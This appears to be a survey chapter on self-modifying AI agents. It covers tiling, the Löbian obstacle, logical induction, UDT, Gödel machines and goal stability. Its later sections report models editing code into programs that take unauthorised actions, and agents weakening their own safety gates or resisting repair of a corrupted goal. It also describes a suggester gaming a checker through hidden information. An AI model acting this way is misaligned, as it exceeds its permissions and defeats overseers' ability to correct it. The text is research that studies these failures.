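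T also has a short proof that the long proof exists. If T is inconsistent, it proves everything, and if it is consistent, checking a list of all strings of up to n symbols gives a proof of Con(n). This argument takes only about log n symbols, even if the list would fill the universe. But the parent can't use the result, because inferring Con(n) from "T proves Con(n)" takes the same trust in T that the parent was trying to justify.

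A parent can sometimes get shorter proofs by using a theory that proves no additional theorems about sets. Gödel–Bernays set theory (GB), which describes classes as well as sets, proves exactly the same statements about sets as ZFC, which is ZF with the axiom of choice. Let N be a tower of n twos, so that for n = 5 it is 2^65,536. Pudlák shows that GB can prove that ZFC has no contradiction of up to N symbols in a proof of length at most a fixed power of n, while any proof of this in ZFC has length at least a fixed power of N. A parent that uses GB could therefore rule out contradictions in a ZFC copy's proofs up to lengths that no machine will ever reach. The copy can't do the same for its own ZFC copy, because it no longer has GB.

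A chain of agents can thus use up either its proof budget or its strength. The next table compares a chain that keeps the theory T, at the assumed cost of 10n, with one that starts twelve steps up the ladder of theories and gives every successor the theory one step down:

| Generation | With a fixed theory | With a fixed limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | T, 10¹² symbols | T+12, 10¹² symbols |
| 1 | T, 10¹¹ symbols | T+11, 10¹² symbols |
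| 6 | T, 10⁶ symbols | T+6, 10¹² symbols |
| 12 | T, 1 symbol | T, 10¹² symbols |

An agent with a smaller limit loses long proofs, including proofs of simple facts about large programs. An agent with a weaker theory keeps those proofs but loses some general theorems, such as Goodstein's theorem. The ladder of theories is also much easier to extend than the length limit. To last twelve more generations, the chain with a fixed theory would have to start with a limit of 10²⁴ symbols, but the chain with a fixed limit could start at T+24, which hardly lengthens its program.

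A chain can also combine the two. The last agent in the right-hand column still has its full budget, so it can keep T and start shortening its limit instead.

### Copies with a stronger theory

A parent can vouch for a copy whose theory is stronger than its own if it limits the length of the proofs it trusts, but not if proofs can be any length. Con(n) means that the stronger theory has no proof of a contradiction of length n or less. If Con(n) is true, the parent's theory can prove it by listing every proof up to that length and checking that none ends in a contradiction. It is still unknown whether the parent would have enough computation to prove Con(n).

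Pudlák conjectures that if a copy's theory proves the parent's theory consistent, the parent usually can't rule out n-symbol contradictions in the copy's theory with proofs of length polynomial in n. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) considers someone who accepts only a weak theory and wonders whether Peano arithmetic is consistent. If the conjecture is true, any proof she accepts rules out only contradictions much shorter than the proof, so she may still think it worth looking for a contradiction. Proving the conjecture would also settle the P versus NP problem, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Nobody expects that soon, and *Polynomial Consistency Proofs*, a message to the same mailing list as Friedman's, calls the main question "wide open".

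For some additions to the copy's theory, the parent can rule out short contradictions with proofs of polynomial length. Pavel Hrubeš constructed true sentences that each have this property, even though the parent's theory can't prove them. His sentences refer to their own provability and have no other use. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) deals with a more natural case, in which the copy uses PA with an added axiom called slow consistency. This axiom is a weaker form of the claim that PA is consistent, but PA still can't prove it. A parent that uses PA can again rule out short contradictions in the copy's theory with proofs of polynomial length.

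Pudlák shows that if R has short proofs that S has no short contradictions, and S has short proofs that T has none, then R has short proofs that T has none. So if every theory had such proofs for the theory one full step stronger, a parent would have them for theories any fixed number of steps stronger than its own. Pudlák takes this as a reason to doubt that short proofs always exist for even one full step. All of these results concern consistency, and a parent that wants what its copy proves to be true needs more than consistency.

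### Writing, checking and searching

The estimates so far count the symbols in a proof, not the time needed to find it. A blind search takes exponential time, but if P equals NP, a program could find a proof of n symbols in time polynomial in n, a possibility Gödel raised in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann. The parent doesn't need to search for the partial truth argument, because a short program can use Pudlák's method to write out the proof for any n, in time roughly proportional to the proof's length.

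The parent can't avoid writing out the proof by checking that short program instead, because it would then know only that a proof exists.

Checking a proof takes less memory than storing all of it. Pudlák compares it to a lecture at a blackboard, where a formula has to stay on the board only until the lecturer uses it for the last time. A copy can therefore check a proof much larger than its memory if the proof arrives piece by piece. Translating a proof from one of the usual systems to another increases its length by at most a fixed power. But if a checker doesn't allow intermediate lemmas, some proofs grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials, so a limit in symbols is of little use unless the parent also fixes the proof format.

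*Proof-carrying code* leaves the search for a proof to the builder of a program, so the user only has to check it. George Necula and Peter Lee developed it at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. In one of their examples, an operating system runs small programs from strangers to select network packets. The system's owner publishes a safety policy, for instance that a program may read only the packet and write only to its own working memory. The builder sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The owner's machine works out from the program's text which formula the proof has to establish, then checks the proof.

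The machine needs to trust the builder no more than it would a suggester. If someone alters the program in transit, the machine rejects it unless the proof still fits, in which case the altered program also obeys the policy. The machine can run an accepted program at full speed without monitoring it.

A parent could treat a proposed successor in the same way. Someone with more computing power could design the successor and supply the proof, and the parent would only need enough computation to check it. This works well for a packet filter, because the proof concerns what a few instructions do to memory. It is harder for a successor that acts on its own proofs, because the supplied proof must also show that the conclusions of those later proofs will be true. The bounds above therefore apply to the length of the supplied proof, whoever writes it.

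If the parent keeps running, it can instead approve the copy's proofs one at a time. For proofs of n symbols, each check takes about n units of computation, whereas vouching in advance takes 10n under the assumption used above. Checking therefore takes less computation in total for up to nine actions, and vouching takes less for eleven or more. If vouching takes n² units, the totals are equal only after n actions, which is a million actions for proofs of a million symbols.

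## Copies that act on probabilities instead of proofs

A parent that can't find a proof, or lacks the computation to search for one, could instead judge an action, such as building a copy, by its expected value, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Löb's theorem is about proof and doesn't automatically apply to such an agent. But if T proves that writing 2 and 6 leads to G, nothing the copy later observes will undo that proof, whereas a single observation can lower an action's expected value enough to make it a bad choice.

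An agent split into a suggester and a checker can choose badly if the suggester knows something the checker doesn't. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper illustrates this with a coin. In a version of their example, an action pays $50 if a fair coin lands heads and $10 if it lands tails, for an average of $30. The checker approves any action with an expected value above $20, so it approves this one. But if the suggester can see the coin and proposes the action only after tails, the copy gets $10 every time it acts, even though the checker's arithmetic was correct. If the suggester also proposes the action after some heads, the average payoff is at least $20 only if it proposes the action on at least a third of heads.

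The checker could instead calculate the action's value *given that the suggester proposed it*. But it would then need to know how the suggester works, and the two were separated to make that knowledge unnecessary.

Extra information does help an agent that picks the best available action instead of accepting anything above a threshold. Suppose the agent can take either the bet or a guaranteed $20. If it can't see the coin, it takes the bet and averages $30. A copy that sees the coin takes the bet after heads and the $20 after tails, so it averages $35. The parent can therefore welcome a better-informed copy without predicting its choice, as long as it has reason to trust the copy's estimates, and that trust is the probabilistic counterpart of the soundness schema.

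### Knowing one's own probabilities

In 2013, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz worked out how much an agent can consistently know about its own probabilities. Under their *reflection principle*, whenever the probability an agent gives a statement lies strictly between two fractions, the agent is certain that it does. An agent that gives rain a 70% probability is certain that its figure lies between 69% and 71%, and between 69.99% and 70.01%, but the principle doesn't make it certain that the figure is exactly 70%.

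The sentence "you give me less than 30%", addressed to the agent, shows why the margin is necessary:

- If the agent gave the sentence less than 30%, it would be certain of doing so. But that is what the sentence claims, so the agent would have to give it 100%.
- If the agent gave it more than 30%, it would be certain of that too. The sentence would then be certainly false, and the agent would have to give it 0%.
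- Only exactly 30% is left. The agent is certain that its figure is within any margin of 30%, but it gives a 30% chance to the figure being lower and a 70% chance to its being 30% or more.

If the agent knew the exact figure, it would see that the sentence is false and give it 0%, and the contradiction would return.

As Demski and colleagues recount, Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, though he gave no positive tiling result. The sentence "you give me less than 100%" shows one place where Löb's proof breaks. By the same argument, the agent must give this sentence a probability of 100%, so it is certain of the sentence and also certain that it isn't completely certain of it. But Löb's proof requires that whenever a theory proves a statement, it also proves that it can prove that statement.

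For a copy with the same probabilities as its parent, the reflection principle does much of what the soundness schema was meant to do. Suppose the copy writes a pair of numbers only if it assigns a probability above 99% to the claim that doing so leads to G. If the shared probability for a particular pair is above 99%, the parent is as confident as the copy. If it is below 99%, the parent is certain that the copy won't write that pair. This reasoning fails only if the probability is exactly 99%. But the principle relates an agent's probabilities to themselves at a single moment, so the parent can't use it to decide how far to trust a copy that has seen or calculated more.

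Agents that reason with probabilities can also delay forever. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* describes a line of agents that consult a reflective oracle. This is an idealised device, derived from Christiano's logic, that answers questions about what programs will probably do, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. Each agent presses a button unless it is certain that a later agent will. If the oracle left any doubt about whether a later agent would press, the current agent would press, so someone would certainly press. The only consistent answer is therefore that the button will certainly be pressed. But then no agent has a reason to press it, and the oracle can consistently report that none of them does. Christiano's logic fails in a similar way.

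The 2013 result also proves only that suitable probabilities exist and doesn't give a program that calculates them. *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* points out that no computable assignment of probabilities can fully respect first-order logic, the ordinary logic of theories such as PA. An assignment that did would give every theorem 100% and every refutable statement 0%. A program that calculated it could sort statements into two groups, with all the theorems in one and all the refutable statements in the other. Logicians have proved that no program can do this.

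### Logical induction

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues therefore settle for probabilities that improve with time. Their algorithm, a *logical inductor*, assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and keeps revising those probabilities. The statements include unsolved conjectures, claims about the outputs of programs too slow to run, and claims about the algorithm's own probabilities.

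The algorithm works like a market in which simulated traders buy and sell shares in statements. A share pays $1 if its statement turns out to be true, so the algorithm uses the share's price as the statement's probability. Each day it must set prices so that no reasonably fast trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. For example, suppose nine out of ten slow programs in some easily generated list output 0. If the algorithm kept pricing "this program outputs 0" at 50 cents, a trader could make unlimited profits by buying every such share. The price therefore has to move toward 90 cents, and it can do so long before anyone could run the programs.

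Demski and colleagues describe this as a relaxed version of an old test of rational belief, which an agent passes if no bookmaker can offer it bets that it will accept and is guaranteed to lose money on. A bookmaker that has calculated further than a bounded agent can always find such bets, so a logical inductor only has to avoid being easy to exploit.

Logical inductors are interesting to a parent because of their *self-trust* property. Roughly, if an inductor supposes that on some later day it will give a statement a probability above 95%, then on that supposition it already gives the statement at least 95%. Its present probability also matches the average of those it expects to have later. If it sees a 40% chance that it will give a statement 95% by day 200, and a 60% chance that it will give it 10%, today's probability should be 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 10%, or 44%. The inductor can trust its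 later conclusions without knowing what they will be, as the Vingean principle requires.

Both statements hold only up to an error that shrinks as the days pass, and the error is not guaranteed to be below 1% by any particular day. The property also covers the beliefs of the same algorithm on a later day, so a copy that runs different code, or acts foolishly on good beliefs, needs a separate argument.

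The algorithm is computable but far too slow to be practical. Every day it simulates more traders and then looks for prices that none of them can exploit. With just 20 statements and prices in whole cents, an exhaustive search would cover about 10⁴⁰ possible price lists.

### Early attempts at tiling

The first tiling argument for logical inductors covered only a fixed number of steps ahead, and only rival programs simple enough for the agent to work out in advance. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, which the forum user Diffractor posted in August 2018, looks one step ahead at a time instead. At each step, the agent chooses an action and a successor. Diffractor argues that an agent which maximises expected utility will always choose successors that do so too, given four assumptions:

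- *The agent values "I take an action" as highly as the action it will actually take.* This can fail against an opponent that predicts the agent's choice of heads or tails and always wins. An agent that recalculates what the other choice would have brought may value heads and tails at 0.5 each but "I choose something" at 0.
- *The world is fair.* Learning that the agent itself has chosen an action must not be bad news about what that action will bring.
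- *The agent can copy any rival's next move.* Suppose the world rewards a dance, and the agent only half remembers the steps. If another program knows them and the agent can't work out that program's next move, it has a reason to rewrite itself into that program. If it can, it simply makes the same move and stays as it is.
- *The agent trusts its later estimates*, even on the supposition that it will take a particular action.

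The attempt stopped because the proof does not fit real logical inductors. It uses exact equalities, which an inductor satisfies only in the limit. It also fails if the agent sometimes explores by acting at random, but without exploration the agent cannot reliably estimate what would follow from actions it never takes. A commenter objected that the fourth assumption is unreasonable as a general rule. Diffractor replied that the proof needs it only for statements the agent will have settled by the next step, but later became less confident that it holds for all suppositions.

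### Agents that commit in advance

An agent that maximises expected utility can still have a reason to rewrite itself if something in the world predicts what it will do. In the puzzle *counterfactual mugging*, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. After heads, it asks the agent for $10. After tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads. A policy of paying earns $45 on average. But once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so an agent that updates on what it sees will refuse. Before the toss, that same agent would rewrite itself into one that pays, so its way of choosing doesn't tile. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agents, which keep their goals through every rewrite, don't face this problem because their environment responds only to actions.

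Wei Dai's *updateless decision theory* (UDT), from 2009, removes an agent's reason to rewrite itself. A UDT agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything, so it pays the $10. In August 2024, *In defense of open minded UDT* still described UDT's tiling as a conjecture, since no theorem was known. *Understanding Trust*, from March 2025, gives several theorems, which Demski and colleagues present as preliminary "mathematical sketches".

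Demski and colleagues' simplest theorem concerns UDT 1.1, which picks a complete policy at the start. If a policy's value depends only on the behaviour it leads to, and not on whether the agent rewrites itself to get there, then for every policy that includes rewriting, there is an equally valuable one that produces the same behaviour without it. So the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, though it may be indifferent. They find this unsatisfying because a single calculation settles every decision in advance, leaving none for later selves.

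UDT 1.0, the older version, considers one choice at a time and treats its other choices as uncertain. This is more realistic but can leave the agent with a worse result. Suppose the agent must press a red or a green button twice, and doesn't remember its first choice when it makes the second. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks the chance that it pressed red the first time is more than two-thirds, red looks better the second time. Such an agent would like to rewrite itself to always press green. One theorem for UDT 1.0 excludes these cases by assuming, in effect, that each of the agent's choices already looks good to it individually, an assumption that Demski and colleagues call "bold and unjustifiable".

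Their main theorem replaces it with assumptions about how the agent reasons. *Argmax* is the mathematical term for the option with the highest value.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | Each rewrite fixes exactly one other choice and can't trigger a further rewrite. |
| Fine-grained fairness | Fixing a choice by rewriting is worth as much as pretending to rewrite and then making that choice anyway. |
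| Faith in joint argmax | The agent values "whichever later choice belongs to the best pair of choices" at least as highly as the best pair itself. |
| Action coordination | The later choice that looks best by itself also belongs to the best pair. |
| Knowledge of decision procedure | The agent is certain that it will choose by UDT 1.0, without having to know which action that will be. |

Suppose that in the morning a robot can solder its own circuits so that in the evening it must write 2 and 6. The theorem compares this with leaving the evening choice open:

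1. Soldering is worth the same as pretending to solder and then writing 2 and 6 anyway, by fairness.
2. That is worth no more than the best combination of a morning action without soldering and an evening action.
3. The best combination is worth no more than the best morning action together with "whatever evening action belongs to the best combination", by faith in joint argmax.
4. That evening action is the one the robot would pick by considering the evening alone, by action coordination.
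5. The robot already knows that it will pick its evening action this way, so adding this as a condition changes nothing.
6. Soldering is therefore worth no more than the best morning action without it.

The robot trusts its later choice because of how it will make that choice, without having to predict what it will write in the evening. The theorem thus does with expected values what the proof-based repairs tried to do with theories. But the theorem covers only rewrites that are certain to work and that change a single choice, whereas an agent that installs a new program may change all its later choices at once. Demski and colleagues think they could relax this restriction considerably, though not completely. An agent that learns from experience can't discover all the consequences of a permanent change, because some are always still to come.

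### What bounded computation does to the assumptions

Faith in joint argmax is the assumption that a bounded agent is least likely to meet. Suppose the robot has worked out by morning that writing 2 and 6 is worth $20. It will redo the calculation in the evening, and it expects a 1% chance of getting a wrong pair, which would cost $1,000. "Whatever I calculate this evening" is then worth 0.99 × $20 − 0.01 × $1,000, or $9.80. The robot solders in 2 and 6 instead, because that is worth $20. To satisfy the assumption, it would have to value its evening choice as though it couldn't miscalculate. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

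The proof also requires the agent to form expectations about its own expectations. Christiano's reflection principle could make this consistent, but it can't be implemented on a real computer. Logical induction is the natural substitute, but it works poorly with UDT. A UDT agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything because it has done very little computation. UDT also considers everything the agent might observe, which for an agent that learns by calculating includes its own future belief states. A sentence that lists the inductor's probabilities for a thousand statements is far longer than any of those statements, so the inductor has not yet assigned it a probability.

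Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that adds rules for such oversized sentences, so that each day's change in prices becomes an ordinary update on an observation. His rules still allow the inductor to be certain that tomorrow's prices will equal today's, although that certainty is unjustified. Martín Soto and Demski had earlier combined logical induction with a form of UDT, but they did not produce a tiling theorem. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few further conditions on the inductor's beliefs would be enough to prove one.

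A later essay from the same line of work, *Coherent Care*, mentions a second paper and plans for another theorem. It defends UDT but considers its need for a starting set of beliefs a real drawback, partly because nobody has settled which mathematical truths those beliefs should include. A commenter on *In defense of open minded UDT* argued that the tiling conjecture is probably false because the earlier agent faces a different decision from its successor. The 2025 theorems do not rule out this objection, because their coordination assumptions require the separate decisions to fit together.

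*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned manuscript, claims to weaken the most demanding assumption. If the agent undervalues its later choice by at most ε, the advantage of rewriting is also at most ε, because the remaining steps of the proof don't magnify the error. This is easy to check from the six steps above. Errors in the other assumptions add to this bound, so errors of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01 would give an advantage of at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The manuscript also argues that an agent which keeps testing its estimates against actual rewards will bring the *average* error down to zero, given a finite set of actions and some further conditions. One version requires that what the agent does in one situation carry no information about what it does in another, which is a demanding condition for a single program.

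Even if the proof is correct, an average error that shrinks to zero is a weak guarantee for irreversible steps. Suppose the agent misjudges badly on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and is exactly right on all others. After 10,000 days it has made 100 bad judgements, an average of 0.01 per day, and the average keeps falling. But the bad days never stop, and an agent that rewrites itself on one of them may not be running the same learning procedure the next day.

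### Keeping the learning algorithm fixed

The Löbian obstacle would matter less for a system with a fixed outer program and a changing inner one, like the forum proposal. In this system, the outer program would be a learning algorithm, and the inner one would be whatever it trains. The designers would have to justify the algorithm only once, and it might be easier to argue that the trained program will probably behave well than to prove a theorem about unlimited self-rewriting.

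As in that proposal, the inner program may still interfere with the outer one if training produces a program that makes its own plans. A theorem about what the algorithm eventually converges to wouldn't rule this out, because the program may be able to act long before then.

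## Goal stability over many rewrites, by proof and by test

A risk that is negligible for one rewrite can become likely over a long series. If each rewrite independently has a one in a million chance of corrupting the agent's goal, the chance that the goal survives a million rewrites is 0.999999 to the power of a million, or about 37%. To raise that to 99%, each rewrite would need a risk of about one in 100 million. Testing can hardly establish a risk that low. Even if no test fails, it takes about 300 million independent tests to be 95% confident that the risk is below one in 100 million. At one test per second, that is more than nine years of testing for each rewrite.

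Yudkowsky's case for proof rests on this kind of arithmetic, since a proof from true axioms adds no such risk. But the 63% assumes that the risks are independent, that they never shrink, and that nothing repairs a corrupted goal. The table starts from the same risk of one in a million and changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Chance that the goal is corrupt after a million rewrites |
|---|---|
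| Independent, constant risks and no repair | 63% |
| One hidden flaw corrupts either every rewrite or none | 0.0001% |
| The risk halves after every 1,000 rewrites | 0.2% |
| Each later rewrite has a one in 1,000 chance of repairing a corrupted goal | 0.1% |

An agent that relies on proofs mostly faces errors that are shared across its rewrites. If the designers describe the hardware wrongly, every proof that uses their description contains the same mistake. A 1% chance of such a mistake creates about a 1% risk to the goal, whether the agent rewrites itself once or a million times. A bug in the proof checker falls between the first two rows. It exists from the start, but it does harm only when the suggester produces a bad proof that exploits it, and each rewrite is another chance for that to happen.

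The risk of losing the goal at each rewrite may shrink if each version checks its successor more carefully than the previous version did. In an endless chain with independent risks, the goal has a nonzero chance of surviving forever only if the risks add up to a finite total. That chance is 1/2 if the risks are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, but zero if they are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, even though those also shrink toward zero.

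Repair helps less than the last row suggests. Over a million rewrites, the goal would still become corrupt about once on average and stay corrupt for about 1,000 rewrites. The agent could do something irreversible in that time. Repair also requires a record of the original goal and the power to restore it. An agent that judges rewrites by its present goal, like the realistic agents described by Everitt and colleagues, has a reason to resist repair once that goal is corrupt.

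### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, made proof a condition of every rewrite. The machine starts with an ordinary program for acting on the world, which may be far from optimal, and a program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the text of the initial program, the rewards, whatever the designers know about the environment, and the utility function, which is typically the expected sum of future rewards. The machine then works as follows:

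1. The searcher runs small programs, each of which writes a candidate for the machine's next program together with a proof.
2. A proof can grow only by an axiom, a correct use of a rule, or a record of what the machine's own memory now contains. The machine therefore never writes an invalid proof.
3. The machine checks whether the last line is a *target theorem*, which states that switching to the new program at a certain moment gives higher utility than keeping the old one.
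4. If there is still time before that moment, the machine waits for it and then hands control to the new program, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

Recording memory contents saves computation, because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn its output.

According to Schmidhuber's *global optimality theorem*, the machine can accept the first provable improvement without missing a better one that it would have found by waiting. Keeping the old program means continuing the search and switching to whatever it finds. If waiting would lead to a better rewrite, waiting has the higher utility, so the target theorem is false and the machine shouldn't be able to prove it. Schmidhuber assumes only that the axioms are consistent, but the argument needs them to be sound, because a consistent theory can prove a false target theorem. In a relaxed version of the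 design, the machine may also make changes that it proves to be no worse than waiting.

The machine uses its current utility function to evaluate every switch, so it would change its goal only if it proved that the change serves its current goal. According to Schmidhuber, a target theorem also covers all the later rewrites that a switch leads to, so the machine doesn't need a separate proof for each generation. But the machine must then reason about what its future proofs will lead it to do, and Fallenstein and Soares concluded that this reasoning runs into the Löbian obstacle.

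The search also takes a lot of computation. The searcher divides its time among all possible proof-writing programs and gives longer programs smaller shares. With ten possible instructions, a program 20 instructions long gets a share of about 1 in 10²⁰, so the search takes roughly 10²⁰ times as long as running that program alone. Schmidhuber still calls the search optimal in its order of complexity, because this factor doesn't grow with the difficulty of the task. The machine can replace the searcher with a faster one if it proves that the change is worthwhile. For instance, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine saves more time than installing it takes. But the machine has to ignore every improvement whose benefit it can't prove within its time and memory, and Moser and colleagues' result about gates implies that some real improvements have no such proof.

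### The best, the good enough and any improvement

The Gödel machine compares a rewrite with continuing to search. A simpler agent might compare each plan with doing nothing and accept any improvement. Fallenstein and Soares's agent follows a rule of this kind, since it needs a proof that an action does at least as well as its fallback policy.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) criticise rules that accept any improvement, using the example of an asteroid. In one version, the asteroid will kill all eight billion people on Earth unless the agent acts, and there is only one rocket. The agent's search first finds a plan that saves one billion people, then one that saves six billion, and much later one that saves everyone. An agent that accepts any improvement launches the rocket on the first plan and lets seven billion people die. It correctly proved that the plan was better than doing nothing,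 but almost any plan would have met that standard.

| Rule | Plan chosen | Difficulty for a bounded agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any improvement on the default | Saves one billion | A terrible default makes terrible plans acceptable. |
| Accept what is good enough, here at least five billion lives | Saves six billion | Somebody has to choose the threshold. If no plan can reach it, the agent never acts. |
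| Maximise | Saves everyone, if the search ends in time | The agent has to show that no other plan is better, and may still be searching when the asteroid arrives. |

The choice of rule also determines how much power an untrusted suggester has. If the checker approves any improvement, the suggester can choose among all the improvements it finds, including those that serve its own purposes. A high threshold leaves it fewer choices, though a suggester that has information the checker lacks can still exploit the threshold, as the coin example showed. Requiring the best action would let the suggester choose only among equally good actions, but the checker would then need a proof about every alternative.

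A Gödel machine would keep the rocket on the ground if it could prove its search would soon find the better plan. But if it can't prove anything about its future search, it can't prove that acting now is better than waiting, and it may wait until the asteroid hits.

### Agents that choose slightly wrong

Everitt and colleagues' theorem that goals survive rewriting assumes an agent that always chooses optimally. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) kept the same model but allowed four kinds of imperfection, each limited to a small size ε, and calculated the most future value the agent could lose as a result. Except in the last row, the examples below use ε = 0.01 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, so the agent can earn at most 10.

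| Imperfection | Largest loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent picks actions worth up to ε less than the best one. | ε/γ^(t−1) at step t, up to the maximum of 1/(1−γ) | 0.01 at step 1, 1.9 at step 51, and all 10 from step 67 |
| Its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step. | 2ε/(1−γ) | 0.2 |
| Its probabilities are wrong by up to ε. | 2/(1−γ) − 2/(1−γ(1−ε)) | 1.65 |
| It discounts the future too heavily. | Depends on the correct discount factor and the one used | About 87 out of 100, if the agent uses 0.9 and the correct factor is 0.99 |

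Only the loss from imperfect choice grows with time. An agent that has a wrong utility function or wrong beliefs but otherwise chooses perfectly never installs a policy it judges to be worse, so it keeps its original mistake and adds no new ones. An agent that chooses imperfectly may install a policy that is slightly worse by its own standard, and discounting hides how bad that policy will become. At γ = 0.9, the agent gives a loss at step 51 only about 0.5% of its full weight. A rewrite whose loss will reach 1.9 by then counts today as a loss of 0.01, which is within the permitted error.

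The proof is short. If the agent's policy at step t loses δ on average, that loss is discounted to γ^(t−1) × δ at the start. The agent's first choice was within ε of the best, so γ^(t−1) × δ is at most ε, and δ is at most ε/γ^(t−1). Tětek and colleagues construct agents whose loss comes within a factor of γ of this limit. Setting ε to zero gives Everitt and colleagues' theorem.

Because the limit applies to an average, an agent can lose everything in a rare case. Suppose it has a one in 1,000 chance of making a certain observation at the first step. It can install a policy that throws away all later value after that observation. The loss in that case would be 9, but the average loss would be only 0.009, again within the permitted error.

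These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent declines this way. They assume that the agent can change itself in any way and that no person ever corrects it. With γ at 0.99, a total loss becomes possible only at step 918. If the designers really care less about later steps, their loss never exceeds 0.01, but designers often discount only to make the calculation manageable. Telling the agent that it is imperfect might not help, because its reasoning about this would be subject to the same error.

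The result gives a second argument for proof, separate from the one about adding up risks. If an agent accepts a rewrite only with a sound proof that the rewrite causes no loss, there is no small loss that discounting could lead it to overlook.

### Keeping the ability to learn

An agent can keep its goal but lose the ability to learn how to achieve it. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) examines when an agent that modifies itself can still learn from examples. In the paper's model, an agent edits itself only after proving that the edit immediately raises its utility. This proof doesn't guarantee that the agent can still learn, because the agent measures utility on the limited data it has.

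Suppose an agent sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two groups by the sign of a polynomial, and can rewrite itself to use polynomials of higher degree. A polynomial of degree 9 can fit any grouping of ten numbers, so once the agent uses such polynomials, a perfect fit to ten examples is no evidence that it will sort an eleventh number correctly. The *VC dimension* of a set of predictors is the size of the largest set of examples that they can group in every possible way. It is ten for polynomials of degree up to 9, and it rises by one with each further degree.

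Wang, Dorchen and Jin consider all the predictors the agent could reach through any series of edits its rule permits. They prove that the agent can still learn reliably from any source of data if and only if this whole collection has a finite VC dimension. Limiting each version separately isn't enough. If every version contained just one predictor, each would have the lowest possible VC dimension, yet a series of such versions might reach every possible predictor. If the utility function also rewards capacity, the agent can keep proving that its next edit is worthwhile until no amount of data is enough for it to learn reliably.

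They propose a *two-gate rule* to prevent this. An edit has to pass both tests:

- *Validation.* The new version's error on separate data must be lower than the old version's by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the most that any measured error is likely to differ from the true one, and τ is the improvement the designers demand.
- *Capacity.* The new version's predictors must belong to a collection of limited VC dimension that the designers fixed before looking at the validation data.

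The validation gate uses 2ε because the old version's true error may be up to ε lower than measured, and the new version's up to ε higher. If ε is 2 percentage points and τ is 1, the measured error must fall by at least 5 points. With high probability, every accepted edit then lowers the true error by at least 1 point, so an agent that starts with a 30% error can make at most 20 edits if the best predictor in the collection has a 10% error. The same validation data can be used to test every edit, as long as nobody uses it to choose the collection or the thresholds.

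The guarantee fails if the agent can edit the gates. An agent that gains utility from extra capacity has a reason to weaken the capacity gate, so the gate needs a safeguard, and that safeguard needs one too. Wang, Dorchen and Jin suggest requiring every edit to the gates to preserve the same limit, but don't claim to have solved the problem. The theorem also assumes that examples keep coming from one fixed source, but an agent that acts on the world changes the examples it will see. Finally, the rule protects the agent's ability to learn, not its goal, so the agent could still learn efficiently to do something harmful.

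### Testing each rewrite

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) takes its name from Schmidhuber's design but replaces the proof with a test. It keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one as the starting point for a new version, and scores the new version on benchmarks. It can therefore adopt changes whose benefit nobody can prove, but the score only measures how the new version performs under the test's conditions.

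*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when those conditions change. In the experiments, a language model repeatedly edits a program that handles requests under permission rules, such as when a user's consent allows it to publish something. The model tries to make the program run with fewer resources or, in some experiments, easier to maintain. Every series of edits begins with a correct program. The researchers count unauthorised actions separately from completed work, so a program can't succeed by refusing every request.

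A typical edit avoids repeated permission checks by storing the result and checking again only when the user's access token changes. This works until the service introduces permissions that depend on another person's. That person's permission can end without changing the user's token, and the edited program then keeps acting on an outdated result.

The researchers introduced such a dependency after four generations in 72 series of edits, split equally among three language models. Until then, every program had to pass the full set of tests. Afterwards, 22 of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions. Those edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended instead to leave permitted work undone, while Qwen3 Coder's remained correct, as did all the original programs. The researchers then continued each series under different rules for using the old and new test results:

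| Results that decide which program the model edits | Results that decide which program runs | Unsafe programs at the end, out of 72 | Unsafe on separately written tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 22 | 23 |
| New | Old | 22 | 23 |
| Old | New | 0 | 2 |
| New | New | 0 | 0 |

Having new tests was therefore not enough. Unsafe programs stopped running only when the new results decided which program ran.

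Another experiment used the Darwin Gödel Machine's functions for choosing parents, updating the archive and scoring. In 22 of 48 series, the old scores kept an unsafe program in first place through 100 rounds of editing, although each of those archives contained a correct program. When the researchers updated the scores, all 48 series ended with programs that passed the standard tests, but separately written tests showed that three were still unsafe.

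An unsafe program can also survive because no better replacement is found. An agent that acts only on proofs falls back on a harmless default, but many improvement loops keep running the last program. Zhang and colleagues gave two models the same 42 faulty programs to repair. In 14 cases, the current program and both proposed repairs failed the tests. Keeping the current program left all 14 unsafe, while restoring the original made all 14 safe.

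The original program also helped with repair. Three other models worked on the 42 faulty programs for six generations. At the end, 14 programs were still unsafe when the models had edited the latest version, compared with only one when they had edited the original. The original can serve as the uncorrupted record that repair requires, but only while it remains correct under the current rules. If every program in the archive fails, the system has to stop until the model finds one that passes.

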